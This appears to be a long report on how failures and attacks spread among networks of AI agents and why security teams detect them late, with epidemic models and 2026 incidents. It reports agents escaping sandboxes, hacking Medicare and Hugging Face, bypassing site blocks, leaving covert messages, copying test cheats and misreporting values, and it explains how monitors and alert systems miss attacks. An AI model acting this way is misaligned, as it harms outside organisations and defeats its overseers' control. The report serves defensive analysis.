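With β = 2 and h = 0.2, agents lean mildly towards the first opinion. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses that opinion 69% of the time, so the group moves towards it. If 90% of the group starts on the other side, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to 8%. Hardly any agent switches, so the group stays with an opinion it would not have reached from an even start. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed groups to get stuck in this way.

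### Fifteen kinds of failure

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, published in March, built small simulated markets and workplaces to look for 15 kinds of failure. Twelve fall into three categories. In incentive exploitation, agents pursue their own targets and reach a result that is bad for the whole. In collective-cognition failures, a group reaches a wrong conclusion because of majority opinion or status. In adaptive governance failures, no agent stops to ask a question, settle a dispute or change the plan. The main results include these:

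| Category | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive exploitation | Three sellers of identical goods set prices for ten rounds | Prices rose or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs |
| Incentive exploitation | Three agents divide up compulsory tasks, some of them unrewarding | The team failed to cover every task in 9 of 18 runs |
| Incentive exploitation | One drone agent tells another how valuable each target is | The first agent misreported values in all 8 runs |
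| Collective cognition | Ten agents and a summarising agent assess a false news story | The final verdict was "true" in 6 of 10 runs |
| Collective cognition | Five agents handle a treatment plan, and one, a senior doctor, recommends the wrong treatment | 0 of 10 plans were wrong, but 10 of 10 were when later agents read that the doctor was very experienced |
| Adaptive governance | Trading agents follow a user's plan while the news turns against it | Only 1 of 12 runs changed course early |
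| Adaptive governance | Agents in a chain receive an ambiguous travel or trading request | No run asked the user what the request meant |

The remaining three kinds are competition that overloads a shared resource, loss of meaning as messages pass from agent to agent, and hidden signalling. In ten runs testing hidden signalling, two agents tried to pass a secret number through messages that a third agent inspected, and they failed every time.

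The numbers are small, and some explanations are doubtful. Huang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the wrong verdicts on the news story to majority pressure, but in four of the six, more agents had called the story false than true. The summarising agent may have given more weight to the story's famous sources and large audience. In the medical case, the researchers supplied both the mistaken doctor and the note about experience. The result shows that later agents can stop acting as independent checks, but not how often such a mistake would arise by itself.

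### Why tests of single agents miss these failures

A test of one agent has to include the material that the agent will later read. In these cases, the harmful material came from other agents once the system was running. GPT-4o working alone always asked what the user meant by an ambiguous request. In a chain, the first agent had to produce an itinerary or an order, so it picked one meaning, such as a particular Springfield, and continued. The next agent might then receive a definite destination and have no reason to ask.

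A group of agents can also make worse decisions than a single agent. Anthropic divided facts among four agents so that the facts they all had favoured the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was correct nearly every time. Most groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although groups running on Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%.

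Testing one copy of an agent also doesn't show what happens when many copies make the same choice. In an exercise where agents built a game together, 18 of 30 gave their code branches the same name. That choice is harmless when one agent makes it, but a system can fail suddenly when its agents all take the same risk or claim the same resource.

A tester can imitate some of these conditions. In many of Vaid's experiments, one live agent read a record the researcher had prepared, which costs far less than running a large network. But to prepare such a record, the tester must already suspect what other agents might write. In the Amazon case, each seller knew its own pricing rule, but the danger came from the product of the two rules.

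### No hostile message to find

Security software often looks for signatures, patterns known from earlier attacks. Microsoft's worm contained a suspicious request for private financial data, but the Amazon programs produced only valid prices, and the record in Vaid's teams correctly showed that a teammate's code had passed the tests. Searching for copies of a known cheat might not help either, because every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote original code. Each agent also had legitimate access, so there was no intruder to lock out.

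Checking the results can still reveal such failures. A cap would have stopped the book's price at a few hundred dollars, and Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. These checks require someone to define a bad result in advance.

Hostile behaviour can also mislead investigators about its cause. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. The cause was three incompatible instructions, but a security team might have searched for an attacker. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with two older models, most runs either ended by force or never settled.

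### How closely the experiments resemble real deployments

Vaid's tasks were unusually favourable to cheating because no honest solution could pass the visible tests. If Hu and colleagues are right, honest work would limit the spread of cheating much more in a system whose tests are mostly sound. Most of the experiments also began with a planted cheat, and all used programming problems.

The choice of model makes the results harder to generalise. Vaid's networks ran entirely on GPT-5.6 Luna, while a company may combine models from several developers. There is also no stable ranking of models by safety. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests, but Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied most in Hu and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.5 almost never copied at first, but when its code failed and it could try again, it cheated in up to 30% of cases. Anthropic expects agents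 in real use to vary more than its own test groups did, because their histories and models will differ, but still less than people would.

Other experiments are further from practice. De Marzo and colleagues studied groups of agents that had no task, no memory and only two options. Huang, Jiang and colleagues repeated many conditions only three to ten times, and the models they name, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old.

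Some of these differences could make the laboratory look safer than reality. Vaid's networks ran for five rounds, while deployed agents may share files for months, which gives a bad example more time to spread. Failures of this kind also happen outside laboratories. The book prices came from a real market, Anthropic based its test of conflicting instructions on behaviour it had seen in actual use, and OpenAI's agents adopted one another's goals during the incident of July 2026. None of these cases shows how often such failures happen, so an operator would have to measure the rate with its own models, tasks and checks.

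## How the length of the delay determines the harm

An operator that knows how readily its agents affect one another can estimate how much harm a given delay in stopping the spread will allow. The estimate depends mainly on whether the reproduction number, R, is above or below 1. A few extra minutes can multiply the damage when R is above 1, but when it is below 1, the spread ends by itself and a faster response protects few additional agents.

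### A simple model of spread

Suppose that one agent receives a hostile message. Count an agent as affected if it acts on the message and passes it on. As in the OpenClaw tests, the reproduction number is

R = contacts per affected agent × chance that a contacted agent becomes affected

If each affected agent writes to four others and half of them become affected, R is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Suppose also that every hop takes five minutes. The first agent affects two others, those two affect four, and so on. After g hops, the total number of affected agents, including the first, is

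1 + R + R² + … + R^g = (R^(g+1) − 1) / (R − 1)

When R is 1, the fraction is undefined, but each hop adds one agent, so the total is g + 1. The last column of the table uses the 90-minute stopping delay from the refund shop.

| R | After 30 minutes (6 hops) | After 60 minutes (12 hops) | After 90 minutes (18 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127 | 8,191 | 524,287 |
| 1.2 | 13 | 48 | 155 |
| 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 |
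| 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

With R = 2, half of the agents affected in the first hour are affected in its last five minutes. With R = 0.8, the total number of affected agents never exceeds 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, however long the delay.

If an outbreak would affect 8,191 agents in an hour, an operator who responded twice as fast would interrupt it at 127. Halving each agent's contacts from four to two would instead lower R to 1, and only 13 agents would be affected after the full hour. Keeping the four contacts but lowering the chance of success from 50% to 20% would reduce R to 0.8, and the outbreak would end without a response, with a total below five.

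Microsoft's relay worm contained an instruction for each agent to pass it to just one other agent, so its reproduction number (R) was at most 1 and the number of affected agents rose by only one per hop.

### What puts R above or below 1

*Mind Viruses* points out that an attack that succeeds with probability p needs more than 1/p contacts per affected agent to keep growing. In the paper's chains of agents, a harmful instruction reached the next agent 55% of the time when the carrier had stored it in its personality file, but only 17% of the time when the carrier had stored it elsewhere. An outbreak would need about two contacts per agent in the first case and six in the second. Most of the failures in the second case occurred because the carrier never mentioned the instruction.

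Even a resistant model can cross the threshold of R = 1 if it has enough contacts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates R for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in the LivePI benchmark, where 10.7% of attacks on it succeeded. R is 0.96 with nine contacts and 1.07 with ten. With 20 contacts, R is 2.14 and one compromised agent has an 85% chance of starting an outbreak. Otherwise, the first few agents happen to affect nobody and the chain dies out. The calculation assumes that every successful attack also spreads, so it probably overstates the danger from attacks that don't copy themselves.

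A low rate of misbehaviour in ordinary work is not evidence that R is low. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 scenarios at the Chinese company Tencent. Agents from four model services took a prohibited action 0% to 5% of the time on normal tasks, but 40% to 95% of the time when they inherited a task that another model had already steered towards that action. Each test covered a single handover and did not check whether the agent would pass the plan on, so these rates are not values of R.

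Wu and colleagues separate the chance that a first agent goes wrong from the spread that follows. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, 10,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Operators of large deployments should therefore expect some first failures and keep R, the average number of other agents that each failed agent directly causes to fail, well below 1. Each first failure affects 1 / (1 − R) agents on average, which is 5 when R is 0.8 but 100 when R is 0.99.

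### When a team cleans up agents one by one

In the model so far, all harmful activity stops at the same moment. A security team may instead repair affected agents one at a time while the others keep running. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024), one of the first epidemic models for language-model agents, includes this kind of recovery.

Their attack used an altered image that made agents give harmful answers. In each round of chat, a random half of the agents questioned the other half and sent along an image from their albums. Let c be the share of agents that carry the altered image, β the chance that a questioner carrying it infects a clean partner, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. Then

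dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term gives new infections, and the second gives recoveries. The first contains c(1 − c) because a carrier has to question a clean agent to infect it, and the 2 because there are half as many chats as agents.

While nearly all agents are clean, a carrier infects β/2 others per round. It recovers with probability γ each round, so it stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average. R, the average number of agents a carrier infects before it recovers, is therefore β/(2γ), and the image spreads only if β is greater than 2γ. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R is 4, and the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β = 75%. A faster response lowers R in this model because carriers have less time to infect others. If γ rises to 0.4, R falls to 1 and the infection dies out.

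The required speed may be unrealistic. Gu and colleagues simulated a million agents, and the image reached nearly all of them within 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing, they started with the image in 1,024 albums. According to their equation, reaching a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, now an old model, and met at random, so the result is better evidence of how the mathematics works than of how current systems would behave.

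Zhang and colleagues made a similar projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents from their estimates of R. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents in each cycle of interaction, about 95% to 97% of agents would be infected in the long run. Cleaning half of them every cycle would still leave 37% to 58% infected, because a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. Their equations imply that operators would have to clean 67% to 81% per cycle, depending on the model, to end the outbreak. No human team could clean that many if a cycle lasts a few minutes. With one contact per cycle instead of five, cleaning half would be enough to end the outbreak.

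### How the model compares with data

*Share-Borne AI Virus* allows a rough check of the formula. Its largest simulations had 30 agents that exchanged only files, and three of the agents carried the attack at the start. Agents infected in the first 15 time steps infected 1.66 others on average, and a typical hop took ten steps. With these values, the formula gives about 16 infected agents after 20 steps and 90 after 50. The simulations had about 8 to 13 after 20 steps and could never have more than 30. Infections grew by roughly one agent every two steps, rather than doubling repeatedly as they would under the formula.

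One reason is that agents did not encounter the attack often. In a set of smaller simulations, an agent that read an infected file became infected 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean agents read were infected. The other reason is that fewer clean agents were left to infect. For agents infected between steps 16 and 30, R was already between 0.41 and 0.94. These estimates are imprecise because they come from three runs per model.

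Data from live networks are harder to interpret. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) tracked mentions of particular capabilities, such as trading or automation, in posts by about 47,000 agents on Moltbook. It estimated R at 1.26 to 3.53, with mentions doubling every 11.5 to 13 hours. However, it calculated R as 1/(1 − f), where f is the number of agents that mentioned a given capability divided by the number that mentioned any capability. This formula gives a value above 1 even if only one agent mentions the capability. Agents with similar instructions might also have raised the same topic independently, and for risky capabilities, the timing of the posts was consistent with chance. The study also measured mentions rather than harmful actions, so it does not establish that an agent worm would spread on Moltbook.

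### Counting harmful actions

The number of affected agents is an incomplete measure of harm, because each agent can act many times before someone stops it. A second measure is

harmful actions = actions per hour × stopping delay in hours

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly 108 hours, according to a count quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of 163 actions per hour. At that rate, a one-hour delay allows 163 actions and the shop's 90-minute delay allows 245.

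The number of actions per day varied widely around the average. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 1,135 actions on the quietest full day and 7,677 on the busiest. A one-hour delay would have allowed about 47 actions on the quietest day and 320 on the busiest, and more during a short burst. An operator that plans for the average could therefore underestimate how much happens in the worst hour.

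Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but together they opened a path into the systems (Fortune, 2026). The count therefore measures attempts more than damage, though more attempts mean more chances of success. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 200 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 56% after 163 attempts and 80% after 320. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent learns from its failures, and this probably makes a long delay worse.

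Response time still matters when R is below 1, because a low R limits how many agents cause harm but not how long they continue. With R = 0.8, an outbreak stops at about five agents, but if each takes a harmful action every five minutes, together they take 60 an hour until someone intervenes.

### Where the model goes wrong

The formula puts no upper limit on the number of affected agents, so it can give a number larger than the network. The fast OpenClaw infection described earlier took just under two minutes per hop, which allows 31 hops in an hour. With R = 2, the formula then gives more than four billion affected agents, over 100,000 times the number of active OpenClaw installations. For large values of R, the formula is useful only in the early stage of an outbreak. After that, the number of agents within reach limits the spread, and a faster response helps only if it comes before all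 of them are affected.

Agents' contacts also overlap. In the 30-agent simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, two contacts of the same agent were about twice as likely to be in contact with each other as they would be in a random network. Infected agents may then reach targets that others have already infected, which slows the spread.

The time between hops also varies. In one run, the infections that began with one of the starting files stopped spreading for 23 steps, then reached five more agents because infected files were still in circulation. A security team that saw no new cases during those 23 steps might have declared the incident over. In another run, a single file directly infected 14 agents over 41 steps. Repairing the agents isn't enough in such a case, because the file can infect them again.

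An average R can be misleading when agents differ. Consider a company with many teams, each with one coordinating agent and ten workers. An affected coordinator affects five workers, and an affected worker affects 0.3 coordinators. One coordinator therefore leads to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 further coordinators, so the outbreak grows by half every two hops. But the average R over a team's eleven agents is 0.73, which suggests that the outbreak will fade. Wu and colleagues instead calculate R from a table of how many agents of each type an agent of a given type affects. In this example, the correct R is √1.5, or about 1.22.

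The outcome is also less predictable when some agents spread the attack more than others. With an R of 1.66, standard epidemic formulas give one infected agent about a two-thirds chance of starting an outbreak if all agents are equally likely to spread the attack. The chance falls to just over one third with the unevenness measured in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. More attacks then die out early, but those that survive may do so because they reached an agent whose files many others read.

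Finally, an attacker can raise R by searching for a better message. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an AI agent to revise its attack for each model until it reached a second agent in more than half of the tests. For GPT-OSS-120B, this took 109 test runs and $1.71 in fees for the target model. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it took 4,002 runs and $198.58, and success stayed near zero for a long time before it rose. The exception was Grok 4.6, where the search stopped after 571 runs, with about 20% of tests reaching a second agent. If an operator measures an R of 0.8, that figure applies only to the attacks it tried, and a determined attacker may need only a few hundred dollars to find one that spreads better.

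## Why security teams notice late

In the refund shop's invented incident, detection took 60 of the 90 minutes. In 2026, an Australian government agency and a US police department took far longer. Each learned that an AI agent had misused their websites nearly three months after it happened, and only because the agent's developer told them. Networks of agents add further difficulties.

### Actions that look ordinary one at a time

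Software that checks each login, message or payment separately can miss harm that comes from their combination. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, treats this as a basic property of attacks on agents, because an agent may have permission for every step of a harmful sequence. In the refund shop, reading an order, summarising a complaint and sending £40 are all routine, even if the complaint is false.

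The steps of an attack can also be weeks apart. Chu describes an attack in which an agent reads a hostile document during a web search and keeps part of it in memory. The stored text then changes what the agent does in a later, unrelated session, and nothing looks abnormal on either day. Chu sorted the papers in the survey by seven parts of an agent system and four timescales. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and none of the benchmarks tested attacks that build up over several sessions. However, one person did all the sorting. The survey also leaves out most industry reports, so companies may already use defences that it does not count.

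Harmful actions are also harder to notice when an agent uses valid credentials. In one case from Anthropic's internal use, Claude Mythos 5 found that a US state agency's website gives every visitor an access token, and it used one to query a database without paying the usual fee (Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The token it sent to the agency's server was as valid as any other visitor's.

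### Requests that change at every hop

Agents often reword a request when they pass it on. In Microsoft's test with an intermediary, none of the attacker's wording remained after the first hop. To find the origin of a suspicious request, an analyst must therefore work out which earlier message prompted it.

Ordinary records often don't show which message led an agent to act. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that a network log may record that one agent called another without recording the instruction it passed on. Suppose each agent in a chain received 20 messages in the hour before it sent its own, and any of the 20 could have prompted it. Tracing a suspicious message back three hops then gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible chains. If every agent recorded which message it was responding to, investigators would have only one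 chain to follow.

### Logs that belong to different owners

Even complete records are of limited use if nobody can read them together. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a mortgage application passes through four agents that check credit, income and property and then make a decision. Each agent writes to its own database, and no record links one agent's result to the next agent's input. If the computers' clocks disagree, the combined records may place an effect before its cause.

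Separate logs also weaken statistical alarms. Suppose three companies each see activity that is 1.3 standard deviations above normal, while their software raises an alert at 2. (The standard deviation measures how much a figure usually varies.) None of them gets an alert. If the three figures normally vary independently, however, their combined deviation is

(1.3 + 1.3 + 1.3) / √3 ≈ 2.25

which would have raised one.

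Averaging data across agents can hide a change in one of them. If one of 100 similar agents starts sending ten times as many payments as usual, the average rises by only 9%. An operator needs to watch each agent's figures as well as the total.

### Agents without a stable normal

Monitoring software often looks for departures from a baseline, a record of how a system normally behaves. This is harder with agents because the same request can lead to different steps each time. Suppose the payments agent sends 20 refunds an hour on average, and the software raises an alert at three standard deviations above that. If the standard deviation is 2, the alert comes at 26 refunds. If it is 8, the alert comes at 44, and an attack that adds 15 false refunds an hour will usually go unnoticed. The shop could lower the threshold, but then it would get more false alarms.

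Baselines also go out of date when a new model or a new kind of task suddenly changes an agent's behaviour. The operator then has to record a new baseline, and the software will treat any attack already under way as normal.

### Gaps in security guidance

Published guidance offers little help with this variation. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks (guides that organisations use to choose protections) against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance on a threat, 2 meant moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 meant a specific countermeasure. The table gives the two categories with the lowest average scores and the two with the highest.

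| Category | Number of threats | Average of all 16 frameworks | Average of the best framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-determinism (agents behave differently each time) | 34 | 1.231 | 1.68 |
| Data leakage | 34 | 1.340 | 1.71 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | 1.543 | 2.06 |
| Memory poisoning (false or hostile text in an agent's memory) | 16 | 1.578 | 2.12 |

An average of 1.231 means that at least 77% of the scores for non-determinism were 1, the lowest possible. The best framework overall came from the Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. The framework gave at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, but specific countermeasures for only 14.5%. For timing and monitoring, the category closest to late detection, the highest average was 1.83. The guide with that score was published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency in June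 2023, before most organisations used agents.

The exact scores deserve some caution. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model propose about 1,700 possible threats, had one certified specialist check them in a first review, and grouped them into the 193. The list may include threats that matter little in practice, and each counts as much as a serious one. They also state that no framework covers most of any category, which contradicts the 65.3% they report for OWASP. Still, the frameworks score poorly enough that a team can't assume following one prepares it for agents.

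### A thousand alerts for ten attacks

Detectors can be accurate and still leave people with too much to read. Suppose a network of agents exchanges 100,000 messages a day, and 10 of them are hostile. A detector flags 99% of the hostile messages, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which is its false alarm rate. Each day it produces

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alerts

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

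Only about 10 of the 1,010 alerts are real. If an analyst needs five minutes to review each one, the day's alerts take 84 hours, so three or four analysts would have to be working at all times, day and night.

The share of alerts that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of messages that are hostile, s is the sensitivity and f is the false alarm rate. When p is as small as 1 in 10,000, nearly everything depends on f. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch one more hostile message every ten days. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the alerts to about 110 a day and the review to about nine hours.

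The team may not have to read every alert before responding. If all the hostile messages belong to one outbreak, finding one is enough to start an investigation. When the alerts are in random order, the first real one comes on average at position (1,010 + 1) / (10 + 1) ≈ 92. One analyst would need nearly eight hours to reach it, and ten working in parallel would need about 46 minutes. Ranking the alerts by risk, as Nelson and colleagues advise, could shorten the search if the ranking is good.

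Many systems ask a person to approve an agent's actions. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a task shared by five agents can produce five approval requests. People who receive too many can start approving them without reading. Requests may also contain too little detail for a careful reader to object. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the description "Schedule follow-up emails" covers five operations, including a query to a database of 50,000 customer records.

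### What organisations noticed in 2026

Actual delays can be measured for several incidents in 2026. The reports describe agents misusing outside systems rather than influencing one another, so they are evidence only of late detection and late notice.

India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said in an advisory of 15 October that AI developers had told it of agents that reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents used credentials that the organisations had left exposed and read business records, some containing personal data. None of the organisations had noticed, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. They learned of the access only after the developers reviewed their own records.

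Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis says that an intruder with working credentials sets off no alarms (quoted in Aryan, 2026, *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*). Acronis sells protection against intruders, but his explanation fits what CERT-In found. The advisory is weaker evidence about how often organisations miss such access, because it covers cases that AI developers disclosed, and an organisation that blocked an agent at once might never appear among them.

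India requires organisations to report an incident within six hours of noticing it (NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*), but such a deadline does not make them notice it sooner.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

The best-documented delay followed a breach of a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into the site and read files that were not public. Emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament allow a detailed timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time:

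| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the security flaw | 88 |

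OpenAI recorded the breach after 54 of the 83 days, having found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It said it spent the other 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public and waited there for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

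*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that, according to the prime minister, the site blocked the agent before the agent found a way around the block. Anyone watching the blocked requests might have become suspicious. The government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect the breach.

A faster reaction to the email could not have stopped the agent, which had already broken in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had set up lasting access. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But the agency did not know about the flaw for almost three months, and someone else could have used it.

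A delay this long also affects the investigation, because an organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had no record of the breach by the time OpenAI wrote. CERT-In advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set the agent to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The agent's instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, so a monitor that checked only for broken rules would not have flagged the submission.

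Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after an AI agent sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026)). The police called the delay unacceptable. Their website had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. The spam filter prevented the harm but did not alert anyone that the tip came from an AI agent. Anthropic ended the automated test only when it discovered the tip, so the same process might have sent others before then.

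Anthropic was also slow to notice more serious incidents in its own security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and several models gained access to real systems (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). The earliest incidents dated from April, and the evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts, the full records of what its agents read and did, for about three months before anyone looked for it. Anthropic started to review the transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that same day.

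### How fast attackers move after entry

Weeks of delay matter most when an attacker needs only hours. CERT-In also found criminals using publicly available AI agents to attack Indian organisations for money. The time from first access to final damage in that campaign fell from days to a few hours, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*. Victims that fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered a larger attack within days.

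This figure describes one campaign, and "a few hours" is imprecise, but it comes from a government agency with no product to sell. Security companies publish their own statistics on attackers' speed, but those statistics come from incidents among their customers, and the companies benefit when the threat looks urgent.

Suppose an attacker needs four hours to do damage, and someone emails the victim a warning as soon as the attacker gets in. A security team that reads its inbox once a day will see the warning in time in only about one case out of six. Services Australia took nearly 36 hours to find OpenAI's email.

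### Defenders also gain speed

AI can speed up detection as well as attacks. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which its models had reached the open internet and attacked real systems (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*). People could not have read that many transcripts, or even checked the results of a detector with a 1% false alarm rate, which would have wrongly flagged 4.8 million of them and required 400,000 hours of review at five minutes each. A search on this scale needs a far lower false alarm rate or several stages of filtering.

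In the example with 1,010 daily alerts, a second program that dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones would leave about 59 alerts and cut the review from 84 hours to five. The benefit would be smaller if both programs ran on the same language model and made the same mistakes.

Anthropic has since built a classifier, a program that sorts an agent's actions into suspicious and harmless while the agent is working. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For the behaviour the classifier recognises, this could reduce a delay of months to less than a second. Such automated defences could also slow an outbreak between agents.

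So far, however, the clearest gains are at AI developers, which hold complete transcripts of their own agents' work. Services Australia had only its website's records, and the Philadelphia police had only a completed form. A developer's classifier also does not protect against criminals who run their own agents on their own computers. Other organisations have to buy or build their own detection. Ganesh Iyer of the security company Trellix, whom Aryan also quotes, advises them to ask sellers for proof that a product can recognise misuse of a valid credential.

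## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

AI agents that OpenAI was testing on separate tasks found a way to exchange messages, pooled their work and, in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began to stop them on 19 July, 68 days after an agent left the first known message for others. Services Australia responded late because it had noticed nothing, but OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble several times before they acted. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

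| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they understood | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave one another messages and reach the internet | An internal team | An agent was using a message board and had internet access it should not have had | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | Alert about a scan of the internal network | On-call responders | Agents in a security test were using a shared service as a message board and a route into the network | Advised that the test could continue |
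| 4–5 July | The shared service fails, and an alert follows | Incident responders | Someone or something had taken administrator control of the service | Replaced the service and let the tests resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents | OpenAI staff | The attack might have exposed OpenAI's data | Asked Hugging Face about that data |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | Agents in the same security test were responsible | Stopped the test |

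OpenAI stopped the test 54 days after agents first reached the internet in May, 22 days after the June alert and 14 days after the first clean-up.

### The first messages

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, many of which had no internet connection. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with ready-made software. OpenAI hosted this service itself, and many agents used it with the same login. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. OpenAI had meant the service to provide downloads, but the shared login also allowed agents to write files. This gave them shared writable state, where they could leave notes without breaking in.

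The main text of OpenAI's technical report describes the agent's activity on 12 May as part of a training run, but the report's table of events refers to an evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls it a training run, so that is probably correct. The difference matters because training, unlike evaluation, makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident.

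The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were probing for weaknesses but saw no sign that they got in. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used a stolen login on 13 May, but the researchers said the probing went beyond that.

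Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July intrusion if it had caught this behaviour in May. That is possible, but detection alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI detected related behaviour in late May and again in June, and the tests continued.

### An alert that did not stop the test

The June alert concerned agents that were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for this test to measure the most its models could do.

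On 26 June, agents in the test gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a network scan, and responders traced the scan to ExploitGym. They also recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Detection took about a day, far less than in most of the incidents described above, but the on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

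OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a responder may find it hard to tell whether an agent is doing its task or exceeding it. Whatever the reason, the delay at this point came from the decision, and a better detector would not have shortened it because the responders already had the main facts.

### The clean-up and what it missed

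Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user and other changes that showed someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' logins and saved its storage for examination. Early on 6 July they started a fresh copy without the flaw that had given agents administrator control. OpenAI also stopped giving new agents the shared login and limited the kinds of request they could make. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

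These are sensible steps against an intruder on a server. However, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were talking to one another. The on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May, but OpenAI had not passed this information to the people who decided when testing could resume.

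### Why the messages returned within a day

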